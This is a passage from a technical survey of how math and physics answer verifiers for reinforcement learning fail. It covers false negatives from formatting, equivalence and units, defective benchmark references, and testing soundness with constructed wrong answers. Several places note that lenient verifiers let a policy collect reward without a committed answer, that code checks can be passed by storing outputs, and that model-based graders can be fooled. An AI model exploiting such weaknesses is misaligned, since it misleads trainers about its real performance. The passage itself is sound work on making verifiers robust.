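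Tightening the relative tolerance r raises the threshold at which off-by-one integer answers start to pass, but makes the verifier reject more rounded decimals. Rounding to k significant figures can introduce a relative error of up to 5 × 10⁻ᵏ, so a verifier that accepts every correctly rounded answer needs r to be about that large. Off-by-one answers then pass when the correct answer is 2 × 10ᵏ⁻¹ or more. For three significant figures, r is 0.005 and the threshold is only 200.

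Requiring exact matches for whole numbers avoids this conflict for counting problems, but some whole-number answers are rounded. The reference answer to a physics problem might give the speed of light as 300,000 km/s, and an exact comparison would reject the more accurate 299,792. A relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would reject it too, since they differ by about 0.07%.

Absolute tolerances can treat different small numbers as equal. CAMEL-AI's wrapper rounds to six decimal places by default. Rounding this way turns both 0.0000001 and 0.0000004 into 0, although one is four times the other.

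### When equality depends on the problem

Whether two expressions are equal often depends on what values their variables can take. Isaac Physics found that SymPy rejected a correct but complicated expression for F/m because SymPy assumes that symbols may be complex numbers. Under this assumption, √(x²) and x are not equivalent. They differ even for negative real numbers, since √(x²) is 3 when x is −3. But they are equal if x is a mass or a length, because neither can be negative.

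Telling SymPy that all symbols are positive would fix this case, but it would also make |x| equal to x, which is wrong in a problem where x can be negative. The verifier needs the problem text to choose the right assumption, yet Xu and colleagues describe the problem as an optional input.

Antiderivatives raise a similar difficulty. Both sin² x and −cos² x are correct antiderivatives of 2 sin x cos x. Their difference is sin² x + cos² x = 1, so a verifier that requires a difference of 0 will reject one when the other is the reference. Accepting any constant difference would solve this, but if the problem also requires the function to be 0 at x = 0, only sin² x is correct and the verifier would wrongly accept −cos² x. A checker written for integration problems could instead differentiate the response and compare the result with the integrand.

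The name of an arbitrary constant usually doesn't matter. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the reference answer contains πk and a correct response contains nπ. STACK handles such cases by trying every way of matching the variables of one expression to those of the other. The number of possibilities grows factorially, so the test works only for up to four variables. It can also accept a wrong answer. Swapping d and t turns the correct formula v = d/t into the wrong formula v = t/d, so the teacher has to specify which variables must keep their names.

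Equations need a different comparison. The equations 2x + 4y + z = 19 and 4x + 8y + 2z = 38 describe the same plane, but subtracting one from the other doesn't give 0. STACK moves all the terms of each equation to one side and divides one result by the other. Here the equations are equivalent because the ratio is a constant, 1/2. This test treats x − 1 = 0 and (x − 1)² = 0 as different because 1 is a double root of the second, but that distinction is irrelevant if the question asks only which values of x solve the equation.

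Order may matter in one part of a list answer and not in another. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the reference is (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5), and the response gives the same four pairs in a different order. The order of the pairs doesn't matter, but replacing (6,3) with (3,6) would change the answer. A verifier that sorts all the numbers would accept that replacement, and one that requires the same order throughout would reject the correct response.

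Even when order doesn't matter, the verifier has to recognise equal elements. STACK writes the members of a set in a standard form and compares the resulting strings. It treats {−√2/√3} and {−2/√6} as different sets, although both contain only −√6/3. A stronger simplification command would fix this example, but STACK doesn't apply it automatically because the command would also expand large powers.

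An interval can be written in several ways, and some of those notations have other meanings. Xu and colleagues found that a verifier had rejected the correct response k < −5 when the reference answer was (−∞, −5). STACK converts inequalities into sets of real numbers so that it can compare such answers, but it then also treats a > 1 and x > 1 as equal. Brackets are harder to handle because the string (1, 3) could be an interval, a point in the plane or a pair of roots. If it is an interval, it differs from [1, 3] only at the two endpoints, which a test at random points would almost certainly miss.

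A missing unit can be harmless, or it can change the value. Xu and colleagues count rejecting 18.8 when the reference answer is 18.8° as a false negative. If the question asked for the angle in degrees, the response is correct, but a program that treats the degree sign as a factor of π/180 will compare 18.8 with about 0.328. If the two answers use different units, such as minutes and hours, the verifier has to convert them to the same unit before comparing the numbers.

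Whether a decimal is acceptable in place of an exact value depends most directly on the answer contract. Xu and colleagues also count it as a false negative when a verifier rejects 85.71 for a reference answer of 600/7, or 1.3% for 1.27%. The first response has a relative error of about 0.005%, so it passes a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The second is off by more than 2%, and a tolerance loose enough to accept it would also accept off-by-one errors when the reference answer is about 43 or more. If the problem asks for an exact value, both responses are wrong. If it asks for a percentage to one decimal place, 1.3% is correct and 1.27% is not.

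Some problems specify the form of the answer as well as its value. STACK therefore lets teachers choose from several equality tests for each question. The table shows five of these tests with (x + 1)² as the reference answer. Each example passes the test in its row but fails the tests above it.

| Test | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CasEqual | The same expression tree | (x + 1)² |
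| EqualComAss | The same expression apart from the order and grouping of sums and products | (1 + x)² |
| AlgEquiv | Algebraic equality | x² + 2x + 1 |
| SubstEquiv | Algebraic equality after renaming variables | (t + 1)² |
| SameType | The same type of mathematical object | 5x |

The symbolic step in a typical cascade resembles AlgEquiv, and the verifier applies it to every problem in a dataset. If a problem asks for the expansion of (x + 1)², a response that repeats (x + 1)² is algebraically equal to the reference and passes. A response of 17 × 23 also passes if the problem asks for that product.

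## Testing completeness with equivalent forms

Measuring how often a verifier rejects correct answers requires answers known to be correct. One way to get them is to rewrite the reference answer. Let g be a reference answer and T a rewriting that keeps its mathematical meaning. T(g) is equivalent to g by construction, so nobody has to judge whether T(g) is correct. If a verifier rejects T(g) when g is the reference, that is a false negative.

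Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Researchers who apply it to language models change the input in a way that should not matter and check whether the output changes. Xin applies it to verifiers instead, in four steps:

1. Take a reference answer from a dataset.
2. Apply every rewriting that fits it, and drop any that produce an empty string.
3. Run the verifier on each rewritten answer, with the original as the reference.
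4. Record whether the verifier accepts, rejects, crashes or runs out of time.

Applying dozens of rewritings to thousands of reference answers gives a very large test set, and the test runs on ordinary processors without a language model. It only checks whether the verifier accepts equivalent forms of a reference answer g, so it works even if g is wrong, but it cannot detect that error.

### One answer in six forms

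Take the coin problem again, with the reference answer written in LaTeX as `\frac{1}{2}`.

| Rewriting | Response | When is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a full stop | `\frac{1}{2}.` | Always |
| Use the larger fraction style | `\dfrac{1}{2}` | Always |
| Add dollar signs, which mark mathematics in LaTeX | `$\frac{1}{2}$` | Always |
| Multiply top and bottom by 2 | `\frac{2}{4}` | Unless the problem asks for lowest terms |
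| Convert to a decimal | `0.5` | Unless the problem asks for a fraction |
| Put it in a box | `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` | If the answer contract allows boxes |

The full stop, the fraction style and the dollar signs change only the typesetting, so no reasonable contract would count these responses as wrong. The other three changes keep the value but can break a stated rule.

Xin is stricter about unreduced fractions and conversions between fractions and decimals, and counts their rejection as an error if the verifier is described as handling them. These forms make up about 12% of the equivalent variants in the test, so most of the variants would still count as equivalent under a narrower definition.

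The verdicts on these forms vary widely between verifiers. Math-Verify rejects answers with a full stop in both its LaTeX and plain-expression settings, but only the plain-expression setting rejects the larger fraction style. The LaTeX setting accepts all the unreduced fractions, such as 2/4, while the plain-expression setting and a string normaliser reject them all, and the three-step cascade from the previous section crashes on them all.

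### Four verifiers and 307,420 verdicts

Xin started with 4,990 reference answers. 2,990 came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, a large collection of problems for reinforcement learning, and the other 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in the datasets. Xin applied 43 rewritings to the answers and ran four verifiers on the results, which produced 307,420 verdicts. Many of these verdicts concern contract-dependent forms or deliberately wrong answers, so the false-negative results use only the 31,266 equivalent variants. For each verifier, Xin also excluded the categories it does not claim to handle, which left about 114,000 verdicts.

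The first two columns of figures in the table are Xin's. The last two are calculated from Xin's counts and rejection rates for each category, and show what the four verifiers accept when all are tested on the same variants.

| Verifier | Variants scored | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 | Accepted without the whitespace category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87% | 78% |
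| Three-step cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87% | 79% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 31,266 | 79.9% | 80% | 97% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 42% | 33% |

The verifiers were scored on different numbers of variants, although Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread "on identical inputs". The string normaliser's 95.2% leaves out 2,696 variants involving sets or unreduced fractions, all of which it rejects. Leaving them out is fair if the aim is to find bugs, since its makers never said it could reduce fractions. Someone choosing a verifier for a training run needs the third column, because the policy will write unreduced fractions whether or not the verifier is designed to handle them. On that measure, the normaliser and the cascade are level, and the spread between the best and worst verifiers is slightly larger than the one Xin reports.

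Xin also recalculated the acceptance rates without the synthetic answers. They were 57.5% for Math-Verify with plain expressions, 84.1% with LaTeX, 87.8% for the string normaliser and 88.3% for the cascade. The normaliser loses its lead of almost 8 points and falls just behind the cascade, although Xin says the order is preserved.

#### Crashes and rejections

The cascade returned a verdict on 87.3% of the equivalent variants and accepted all of those. Its 3,967 failures were all parsing errors. More than half came from unreduced fractions, and all 634 set variants also failed. The other three verifiers always returned a verdict, so all their failures were rejections. Xin therefore reports coverage separately. A programmer would fix the cascade by improving its parser, and the normaliser by adding equivalence rules.

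The cascade and the normaliser would still give the policy the same reward on more than 99% of these variants if the training code scores a crash as 0, as many graders do. They disagreed on only 0.4% of the variants that the cascade could judge. The normaliser rejected about 4,080 variants overall, so nearly all of its rejections must have been variants that made the cascade crash.

#### Whitespace and punctuation

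Xin's most surprising result is that most of Math-Verify's failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop or line break at the end. These caused 93.0% of failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain setting. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and blamed LaTeX parsing. Xin concludes that the problem is mostly untidy strings, which are easy to fix, and has little to do with difficult grammar. If the LaTeX setting handled whitespace and punctuation perfectly, its acceptance rate would rise from 79.9% to 98.6%.

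But the 93.0% depends on how many variants of each kind Xin generated. The whitespace category has 15,704 of the 31,266 equivalent variants, about three for every reference answer. Nothing suggests that half of the correct answers in real responses differ from the reference by a stray full stop or line break. Without this category, the LaTeX setting accepts 97% of the remaining variants and moves from third place to first. Xin acknowledges that models do not write these variants at equal rates, but does not estimate the effect on any model's score.

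The rates within each category are more informative, because they don't depend on the mix. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of the whitespace variants, 37.5% of the set variants and 18.7% of those that changed the size of brackets, but none of the unreduced fractions. Someone who knows how often a particular policy writes each form could use these rates to estimate the overall rejection rate for that policy. The confidence intervals Xin gives, such as 36.5% to 38.0% for whitespace, are probably too narrow because they treat each variant as independent. A verifier that fails on one answer with a full stop is likely to fail on the same answer with a line break.

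The 94% figure also comes from a different test. It is the rate at which a program accepts a reference answer compared with itself, whereas Xin's rates are for rewritten answers. Since that test adds nothing to the answers, added full stops cannot explain the 6% that the program did not accept, but LaTeX parsing still may.

#### Did Math-Verify receive its input in the right form?

Math-Verify can parse LaTeX only inside a LaTeX environment, for example between dollar signs, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The examples in Xin's paper have no such delimiters, and the paper doesn't say whether they were added for the test. If they weren't, some of the rejections would be due to misuse of the library.

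Xin's results give mixed evidence on this. The LaTeX setting accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions, so it must have parsed the LaTeX in those cases rather than compared text. But it accepted only 39.6% of answers that followed the words "The answer is", as one would expect if the formulas in those sentences had no delimiters of their own. Delimiters also separate the full stop from the expression, since in ordinary writing it comes after the closing dollar sign or the closing brace of the box. A test that puts the full stop inside the delimiters, or leaves the delimiters out, is therefore harder to parse than most responses.

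Developers can avoid this problem in their own code. CAMEL-AI's wrapper, for example, has an option to add LaTeX delimiters to both answers before parsing.

Testing the two extraction settings separately also makes Math-Verify look worse than it is in common use. The documentation suggests a single setting for people who know their reference answers have only one form. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment*, from a library for reinforcement learning, searches each response with both settings, and so does CAMEL-AI's wrapper. Xin found that the settings accept 80% and 42% of all equivalent variants and disagree on 49.9%, so about 86% must pass under at least one setting. A combined search would not match this figure exactly, because Math-Verify returns the first expression it can parse. Still, the 53.8% for plain expressions alone is a poor estimate of how the library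 performs in training.

The results for contract-dependent forms support Xin's advice to report the configuration along with the score. Boxed answers passed 75.1% of the time with Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, 8.0% with its plain setting and never with the string normaliser. Answers in scientific notation always passed with the LaTeX setting and never with the other two. These differences are not bugs, but two papers that evaluate the same model with different settings could report very different accuracies.

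### Correct answers that models actually write

Constructed variants show which forms a verifier cannot handle. Measuring how often these failures occur in practice requires collecting real responses and deciding which are correct.

Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and generated responses with four models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They kept 2,000 examples per dataset, 8,000 in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each example by comparing the answer with the reference, taking the question into account. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, including 200 from a fifth dataset on general science. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

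They then ran three rule-based verifiers on the responses from the strongest of the four models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The table gives the recall of each verifier.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
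| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as an average recall of 86%, meaning that 14% of correct responses are rejected. That figure matches verl's verifier, which mostly compares strings. The other two verifiers parse LaTeX and reject only 7% to 8% of correct responses, and average recall across all three is about 90%. A team that uses Math-Verify should therefore expect about half the 14% error rate on datasets like these, although the rate is still 12% on Skywork-OR1.

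Precision was above 99% in almost every case, though Math-Verify scored 98.8% on Skywork-OR1. When these verifiers accept an ordinary response, they are rarely wrong, at least if the response comes from a model that was not trained against them.

Some of the rejected answers could not have been matched to the reference by cleaning up strings. One problem asks for the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon intersect inside it. The reference was the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and a verifier rejected the equivalent n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. In another case the reference was π/4 and the rejected response was 45°. The drop to between 35% and 58% on general science also suggests that the rules suit the answer forms of mathematics datasets and fail on less structured answers.

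Recall was lower for stronger models as well. Math-Verify averaged 92% on the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, well below its recall on the two Qwen2.5 models. Huang and colleagues suggest that only strong models solve the hardest problems, whose answers tend to be complicated, so more of the strong models' correct answers take forms that the rules can't handle. This seems plausible, and it fits the low recall on Skywork-OR1. But the comparison covers only four models, and the two with lower recall also write in a different style, with much longer reasoning, which could lower recall too. Comparing recall on the problems that all four models solved would separate the two explanations.

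### What causes the rejections

Xu and colleagues instead started from rejected responses and looked for correct ones. Of the responses their verifier rejected, 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The false-negative rate could be as low as about 10%, which would be close to the error rates Huang and colleagues found for the verifiers that parse LaTeX.

A response counted as a false negative only if two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini-high, both judged it correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these false negatives by hand and found one mistake, an answer with a missing part. Their count is therefore unlikely to include many wrong answers, but it could miss correct answers on which the two models disagreed. It also excludes responses without a box, so it doesn't include cases where the verifier failed to find an unboxed answer.

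Of the 95,000 problems with at least one rejected response, 40,000 (42.1%) had at least one false negative. False negatives were most common in CN_K12, the dataset's Chinese school problems, where more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

To find the causes, Xu and colleagues defined seven categories with 31 subcategories and had Grok-3-mini-high sort the problems into them. The table gives an example of each.

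| Category | Reference answer | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Language and context | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | f(x) = 2 x | f(x)=2x |
| Notation | 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 6 1/64 | 6.015625 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2,3) | (1;2;3) |
| Choice of symbols | α, β | a, b |

Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation. Xin's test would miss many of these differences because its equivalent variants change the symbols in an answer but never reword it. A verifier could accept all of Xin's variants and still reject a correct answer such as "odd". Xu and colleagues do include stray whitespace in their classification, as one of several kinds of formatting difference. The two studies used different verifiers, so their rankings need not agree.

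Some examples in the classification may not be false negatives. Writing a and b for α and β is harmless if the letters are arbitrary, but wrong if the problem uses a and b for something else. Similarly, 3,14 matches 3.14 if the comma is a decimal comma, as in much of Europe, but it could also be a list of two numbers. The two language models were given the problem when they made these judgements, but a rule-based verifier normally isn't. Some of the 87,000 also depend on how much rounding the problem allows. An error rate for real responses therefore always depends on someone's interpretation of the answer contract. Xin's method avoids this for changes that only affect typesetting.

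### Rejections caused by wrong reference answers

So far, a correct response has meant one equivalent to the reference answer. GPT-4o and the two models used by Xu and colleagues also compared responses with the reference, although three problems with wrong references were found in the process. If the reference is wrong, a verifier that compares answers perfectly will reject the right answer and accept the wrong one. None of the recall figures above count this as an error.

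*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied six physics benchmarks on which leading models had scored surprisingly low. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from four of them, and the benchmarks' own evaluators rejected 250 of its answers. Physics doctoral students then sorted the rejections into three groups. In a benchmark error, the question or its reference answer is defective. In a grader error, both are sound and the model is right, but the verifier rejects the answer. In a model error, the model is wrong.

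| Benchmark | Questions | Rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 (57%) | 95 (38%) | 12 (5%) |

The reviewers blamed the model for only 12 of the 250 rejections. Of the 95 grader errors, 88 occurred on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based verifiers. UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, use evaluators that include a language model.

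#### Grader errors

One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P with a fourth ball on top. The reference answer is (√6/18)P. The model answered P/(3√6), which is equal, as multiplying its top and bottom by √6 shows. PHYBench scores answers by expression edit distance, which measures how many changes turn one expression into the other, and this answer scored 0 out of 100. In a PRISM-Physics problem about a diver, a solution differed from the reference in details such as bx/m versus (b/m)x, and the verifier rejected it too.

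These error rates are much higher than those on the mathematics datasets. If all 26 answers that PRISM-Physics accepted were correct, its verifier rejected 48 of the 74 correct answers to sound questions, or 65%. Many PRISM-Physics problems have several parts with a formula in each, which gives a verifier more chances to fail.

#### Defective questions and references

Some reference answers are wrong. An HLE-Physics problem about the apparent positions of four stars asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the reference is −√2. No cosine is greater than 1, so this ratio can't be negative. According to the reviewer, the benchmark's solution has the correct algebra but an error in the final arithmetic, and the model's answer, 2 − √2, is correct.

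Other questions have no single correct answer. One PRISM-Physics item asks for an electron's time of flight and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distances or speeds. The model replied that there was not enough information, but the reference answer was 33. Better comparison rules cannot help, because the verifier correctly marks the two answers as different.

Ambiguous wording also causes disputes. A UGPhysics question asks whether an object on a spring can return to equilibrium faster with less than critical damping. The reference answer is no, which is right if "return" means settling without overshooting. The model answered yes, which is right if it means reaching the equilibrium position for the first time. The reviewer counted this as a benchmark error because the question doesn't define "return". A stricter reviewer might have expected the model to assume the usual textbook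 meaning.

#### How reliable is the sorting?

Two people independently reviewed 196 of the 250 rejections and agreed on 140, or 71%. A third review settled the 56 disagreements. In 34 of these, the reviewers disagreed over whether to blame the question or the verifier, which does not affect the conclusion that the model was rarely at fault. In the other 22, about 11% of the 196, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. That is more than the 12 errors finally attributed to the model, so the figure of 12 is uncertain. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which could have pushed them towards the same verdict.

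The label "benchmark error" also takes precedence over the others, so if a question is defective and the model's answer is also bad, the case is labeled a benchmark error. The 143 cases include wrong references, ambiguous questions and unanswerable questions, and the totals don't list these separately. The figure is therefore not a count of correct answers that the verifiers rejected.

For the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, experts reviewed questions regardless of how the model had performed on them. They found defects in 30 of 50 questions on CMT-Benchmark and in 21 of the 56 they examined on CritPt. One expert reviewed each of these questions. Ansari and colleagues mention two audits by others that also found defects. Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry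 and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are likely to be wrong.

#### How much the scores change

After the review, Ansari and colleagues removed the defective questions from the first four benchmarks and re-evaluated the models, using a language model as the verifier throughout. GPT-5.6-Sol's scores, averaged over four attempts per question, rose on all four benchmarks. For PRISM-Physics and HLE-Physics, arithmetic shows how much of the rise could come from removing questions alone.

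| Benchmark | Original score | Highest possible score from removing questions alone | Score after removal and re-grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% of 100 | 13.0/74 = 17.6% | 94.6% of 74 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% of 202 | 95.5/116 = 82.3% | 78.7% of 116 |

On PRISM-Physics, removing the 26 defective questions could account for less than 5 points of the score increase, so nearly all of it comes from the new evaluation. The reviewers found no model errors there, so the most likely explanation is that the old verifier rejected correct answers. On HLE-Physics, removing 86 questions could account for the whole increase.

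That makes the HLE-Physics result more sensitive to which questions the researchers chose to review. They reviewed only those on which the model's answers had been marked wrong, so defective questions that it had passed stayed in. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often had a correct solution despite the wrong reference, so the removed questions are not simply the ones it couldn't solve. This defence works well for cases with a clear arithmetic mistake, but less well for ambiguous questions, where a model can also pass by guessing the intended meaning. Reviewing a random sample of the 252 accepted answers would show how many defective questions remain and also reveal any false positives.

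## Testing soundness with wrong answers built to look right

Testing soundness requires answers known to be wrong, and the reference answer is again a convenient starting point. The tester changes its meaning but keeps its appearance, then confirms that the result is wrong. Xin's off-by-one answers are an example of such altered answers. The tester then gives the altered answer to the verifier, and if the verifier accepts it, the verdict is a false positive.

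A good constructed wrong answer resembles something a model might write and is wrong in only one respect, so if the verifier accepts it, that suggests which stage failed. Arbitrary wrong answers are much less useful because almost any verifier will reject them. For example, if the reference is 1/2, almost any verifier will reject 7,431.

### Confirming that the answer is wrong

Suppose a program makes wrong answers by changing the sign of every number in the reference answer. For x² − x − 6 = 0, it turns the solutions −2 and 3 into 2 and −3, both of which are wrong. For x² = 9, it turns {−3, 3} into {3, −3}, which is the same set. A verifier that accepts this answer is right, but the test will record a false positive.

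Other changes can also leave an answer correct. Adding 1 to an antiderivative gives another antiderivative, and swapping the coordinates of (3, 3) leaves the point unchanged. Rounded answers are harder to judge. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which had people label model-written solutions, gives the example of 0.18 against a reference of 0.175. If the reference is itself rounded, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1745 to 0.1755, and only part of that range rounds to 0.18. A tester who changes 0.175 to 0.18 therefore can't call the result wrong without knowing how precise the answer has to be.

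The best way to confirm that a new answer is wrong is to check it against the problem. Substituting 2 into the left side of x² − x − 6 = 0 gives −4, so 2 is not a solution, regardless of the reference answer. If the problem doesn't allow such a check, the tester can compare the new answer with the reference in exact arithmetic. Proving that two expressions differ is easier than proving that they are equal, because it takes only one permitted point where their values differ. The tester should not use the verifier under test for this check, because its mistakes would then affect which cases enter the test.

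Skipping this step can distort the test's results. Gupta and Joshi report that when one study used a model's wrong answers as deliberately incorrect training labels, 16.4% of them turned out to be correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which builds incorrect labels from model answers, re-verifies them for this reason. If 16.4% of the "wrong" answers in a soundness test were correct, a perfect verifier would appear to have a false-positive rate of 16.4%, and a worse verifier that rejected every answer would appear perfect.

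### Eight wrong answers to one problem

In the earlier example, x² − x − 6 = 0, the reference answer is −2 and 3, and the contract requires all solutions in one box. A sound verifier has to reject every response in the table.

| Class | Response | Stage it tests | Fault that would let it pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | `\boxed{2, -3}` | Normalisation | Deleting minus signs along with other punctuation |
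| Off by one | `\boxed{-2, 4}` | Numeric comparison | Too loose a tolerance |
| One solution missing | `\boxed{3}` | List comparison | Accepting any member of the reference set |
| Right numbers in the working | (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0 when x is 3 or −2. `\boxed{-1, 6}` | Extraction | Searching the whole response for the reference |
| Several answers at once | `\boxed{-3, -2, 2, 3}` | List comparison | Accepting any list that contains the reference |
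| Contradictory final answers | `\boxed{-2, 3}`, then `\boxed{-1, 6}` | Extraction | Accepting if any box matches |
| Correct format, wrong value | `\boxed{0, 1}` | Scoring | Giving credit for the box |
| Confident explanation | I substituted both values and they fit, so the answer is certainly `\boxed{-1, 6}`. | Judgement of a model-based verifier | Believing the claim that the values fit |

The order of the contradictory answers matters. If the wrong pair came first, the response might be a legitimate correction, and a verifier could be right to accept it. With the correct pair first, the response ends on a wrong answer.

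The off-by-one answer is too easy to reject on this problem, because any sensible tolerance distinguishes 3 from 4. The three-step cascade accepts off-by-one answers only for large numbers, so the tester has to repeat the test on problems with answers in the tens of thousands. The confident explanation matters only for model-based verifiers, because rule-based ones ignore it. Huang and colleagues fooled some model-based verifiers with much cruder material, such as empty characters.

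Each wrong answer also needs a correct answer in the same form, such as `\boxed{3, -2}` alongside `\boxed{2, -3}`. If the verifier rejects both, it probably can't read lists in boxes, and its rejection of the wrong one is not evidence of soundness. In an extreme case that Ray found, jsonschema, a library that checks the structure of data, accepted none of 80 wrong responses, but only because it failed to parse any of them.

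### Differential testing

Unlike constructed answers, real responses don't come with labels, and labelling thousands of them by hand is slow. Differential testing reduces this work by running a permissive verifier and a stricter one on the same responses, so that the tester inspects only those on which they disagree. If both verifiers are meant to follow the same contract, at least one must be wrong about each of these responses.

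When the two verifiers disagree, the permissive one has usually accepted an answer that the strict one rejected. This is a false positive by the permissive verifier if the answer is wrong and a false negative by the strict one if it is correct, so inspecting these cases can reveal both kinds of error. The opposite disagreement is also worth inspecting, because the permissive verifier may have crashed on a form that the strict one can parse.

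The method misses every mistake that the two verifiers share. If both use a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, they will accept 1,048,576 when the correct answer is 1,048,575, and nobody will look at that response. The two verifiers should therefore have as little code in common as possible.

Ray combines differential testing with constructed answers, so the correct verdict is known for each case. In the mathematics test, each run had 200 cases, 120 of them with wrong answers. In about 100 cases per run, the permissive verifier accepted an answer that the strict one rejected. The permissive verifier accepted about the same number of wrong answers in total, so nearly all of these disagreements were false positives.

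### Ray's deliberately faulty verifiers

Ray wrote three faulty verifiers, one for arithmetic answers, one for tool calls and one for short programs. A tool call is a model's request to another program, written here in JSON, a text format for named fields. To send an email, for example, the model has to name the email tool and fill in the recipient and the message.

The mathematics verifier takes the first number in the response as the answer, without requiring a marker. It ignores contradictory final answers and accepts nearby values. The tool-call verifier only checks that the required fields exist, so it accepts a call to the wrong tool or an email to the wrong person. It also ignores extra fields and extracts a JSON object from surrounding prose. If a call contains the recipient field twice, the parser keeps one value and discards the other before the verifier runs.

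The code verifier runs only a few visible tests, which a program can pass by storing the expected outputs. It also accepts programs that print the right text without returning the right value, and it has no time limit.

Over ten runs with different random seeds, these verifiers accepted an average of 83.2% of the wrong mathematics answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray then added the repairs one at a time and counted the wrong responses that still passed.

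| Verifier | Wrong responses | Accepted at first | Accepted after each repair, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 100 | Require a marked final answer: 28. Reject contradictions: 28. Tighten the tolerance: 0 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 437 | Check the tool's name: 374. Check argument values: 187. Reject extra fields: 124. Reject duplicate fields: 62. Allow nothing except the JSON object: 0 |
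| Code | 100 | 55 | Require the right return value: 26. Add hidden tests: 0. Check the function's name: 0. Add a time limit: 0 |

How much each check removes depends on the order in which the checks are added. The check on function names removes nothing because a program with the wrong function name would already have failed the hidden tests that call the function. The time limit removes nothing because a verifier that hangs doesn't accept the program. The limit would improve coverage, which this table doesn't measure.

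The steps also depend on the mix of test cases, so the 86.9% reflects the test set as much as the verifier. For tool calls, the acceptance rates are almost exactly 7/8, 6/8, 3/8, 2/8, 1/8 and 0, and Ray lists eight kinds of faulty call. The checks on argument values probably look the most valuable because they catch three of the eight kinds. If Ray had generated twice as many calls with duplicate fields, the repair for duplicates would have looked about twice as important.

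The strict verifiers' 0% rates mostly confirm that the repairs do what they were written to do, because Ray designed the faults, the cases that trigger them and the repairs. The tool-call set also contains no correct calls, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored just as well on it. Ray is careful to describe the strict verifiers as stand-ins for correctness and to claim the 0% rates only for the generated cases.

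A smaller test on code did include correct programs, 4 out of 20. The programs were for four tasks in the style of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The faulty verifier accepted all 20, while the strict one accepted only the 4 correct ones.

### Are the ten partial answers a defect?

The ten wrong responses that Math-Verify accepted in Ray's test are "partial answers", which give the right value without marking it as final. Accepting them is an error only if the contract requires a marker.

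The case for calling it a defect to accept an unmarked answer is strongest in training. If the prompt tells the policy to mark its final answer but the verifier accepts the right value anywhere, the policy can earn the reward without committing to an answer. In an evaluation, though, someone who reads "the total comes to 42" would usually accept 42, and rejecting it would measure whether the model followed the format. The ten cases alone don't show which situation applies. A better test would keep the right value in the prose but add a different conclusion, such as "6 × 7 is 42, and subtracting 2 gives 40" for a problem whose answer is 42. Accepting that response would be wrong whether or not the final answer has to be marked.

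Ray ran the same cases through a narrower verifier, which uses SymPy to check only a marked final answer. It accepted none of the 60 wrong responses and, like the broader verifier, all 40 correct ones. Ray presents this as a trade-off because acceptances fell from 50 to 40 of the 100 cases and coverage fell from 90% to 76%, but the 10 responses no longer accepted were all wrong.

The narrower verifier accepted every correct response, so the 24 responses on which it returned no verdict must all have been wrong. It accepted none of the 60 wrong responses, but it therefore rejected only 36 of them and failed to parse the other 24. By the same reasoning, Math-Verify judged only 50 of the wrong responses and accepted 10 of those, or 20%.

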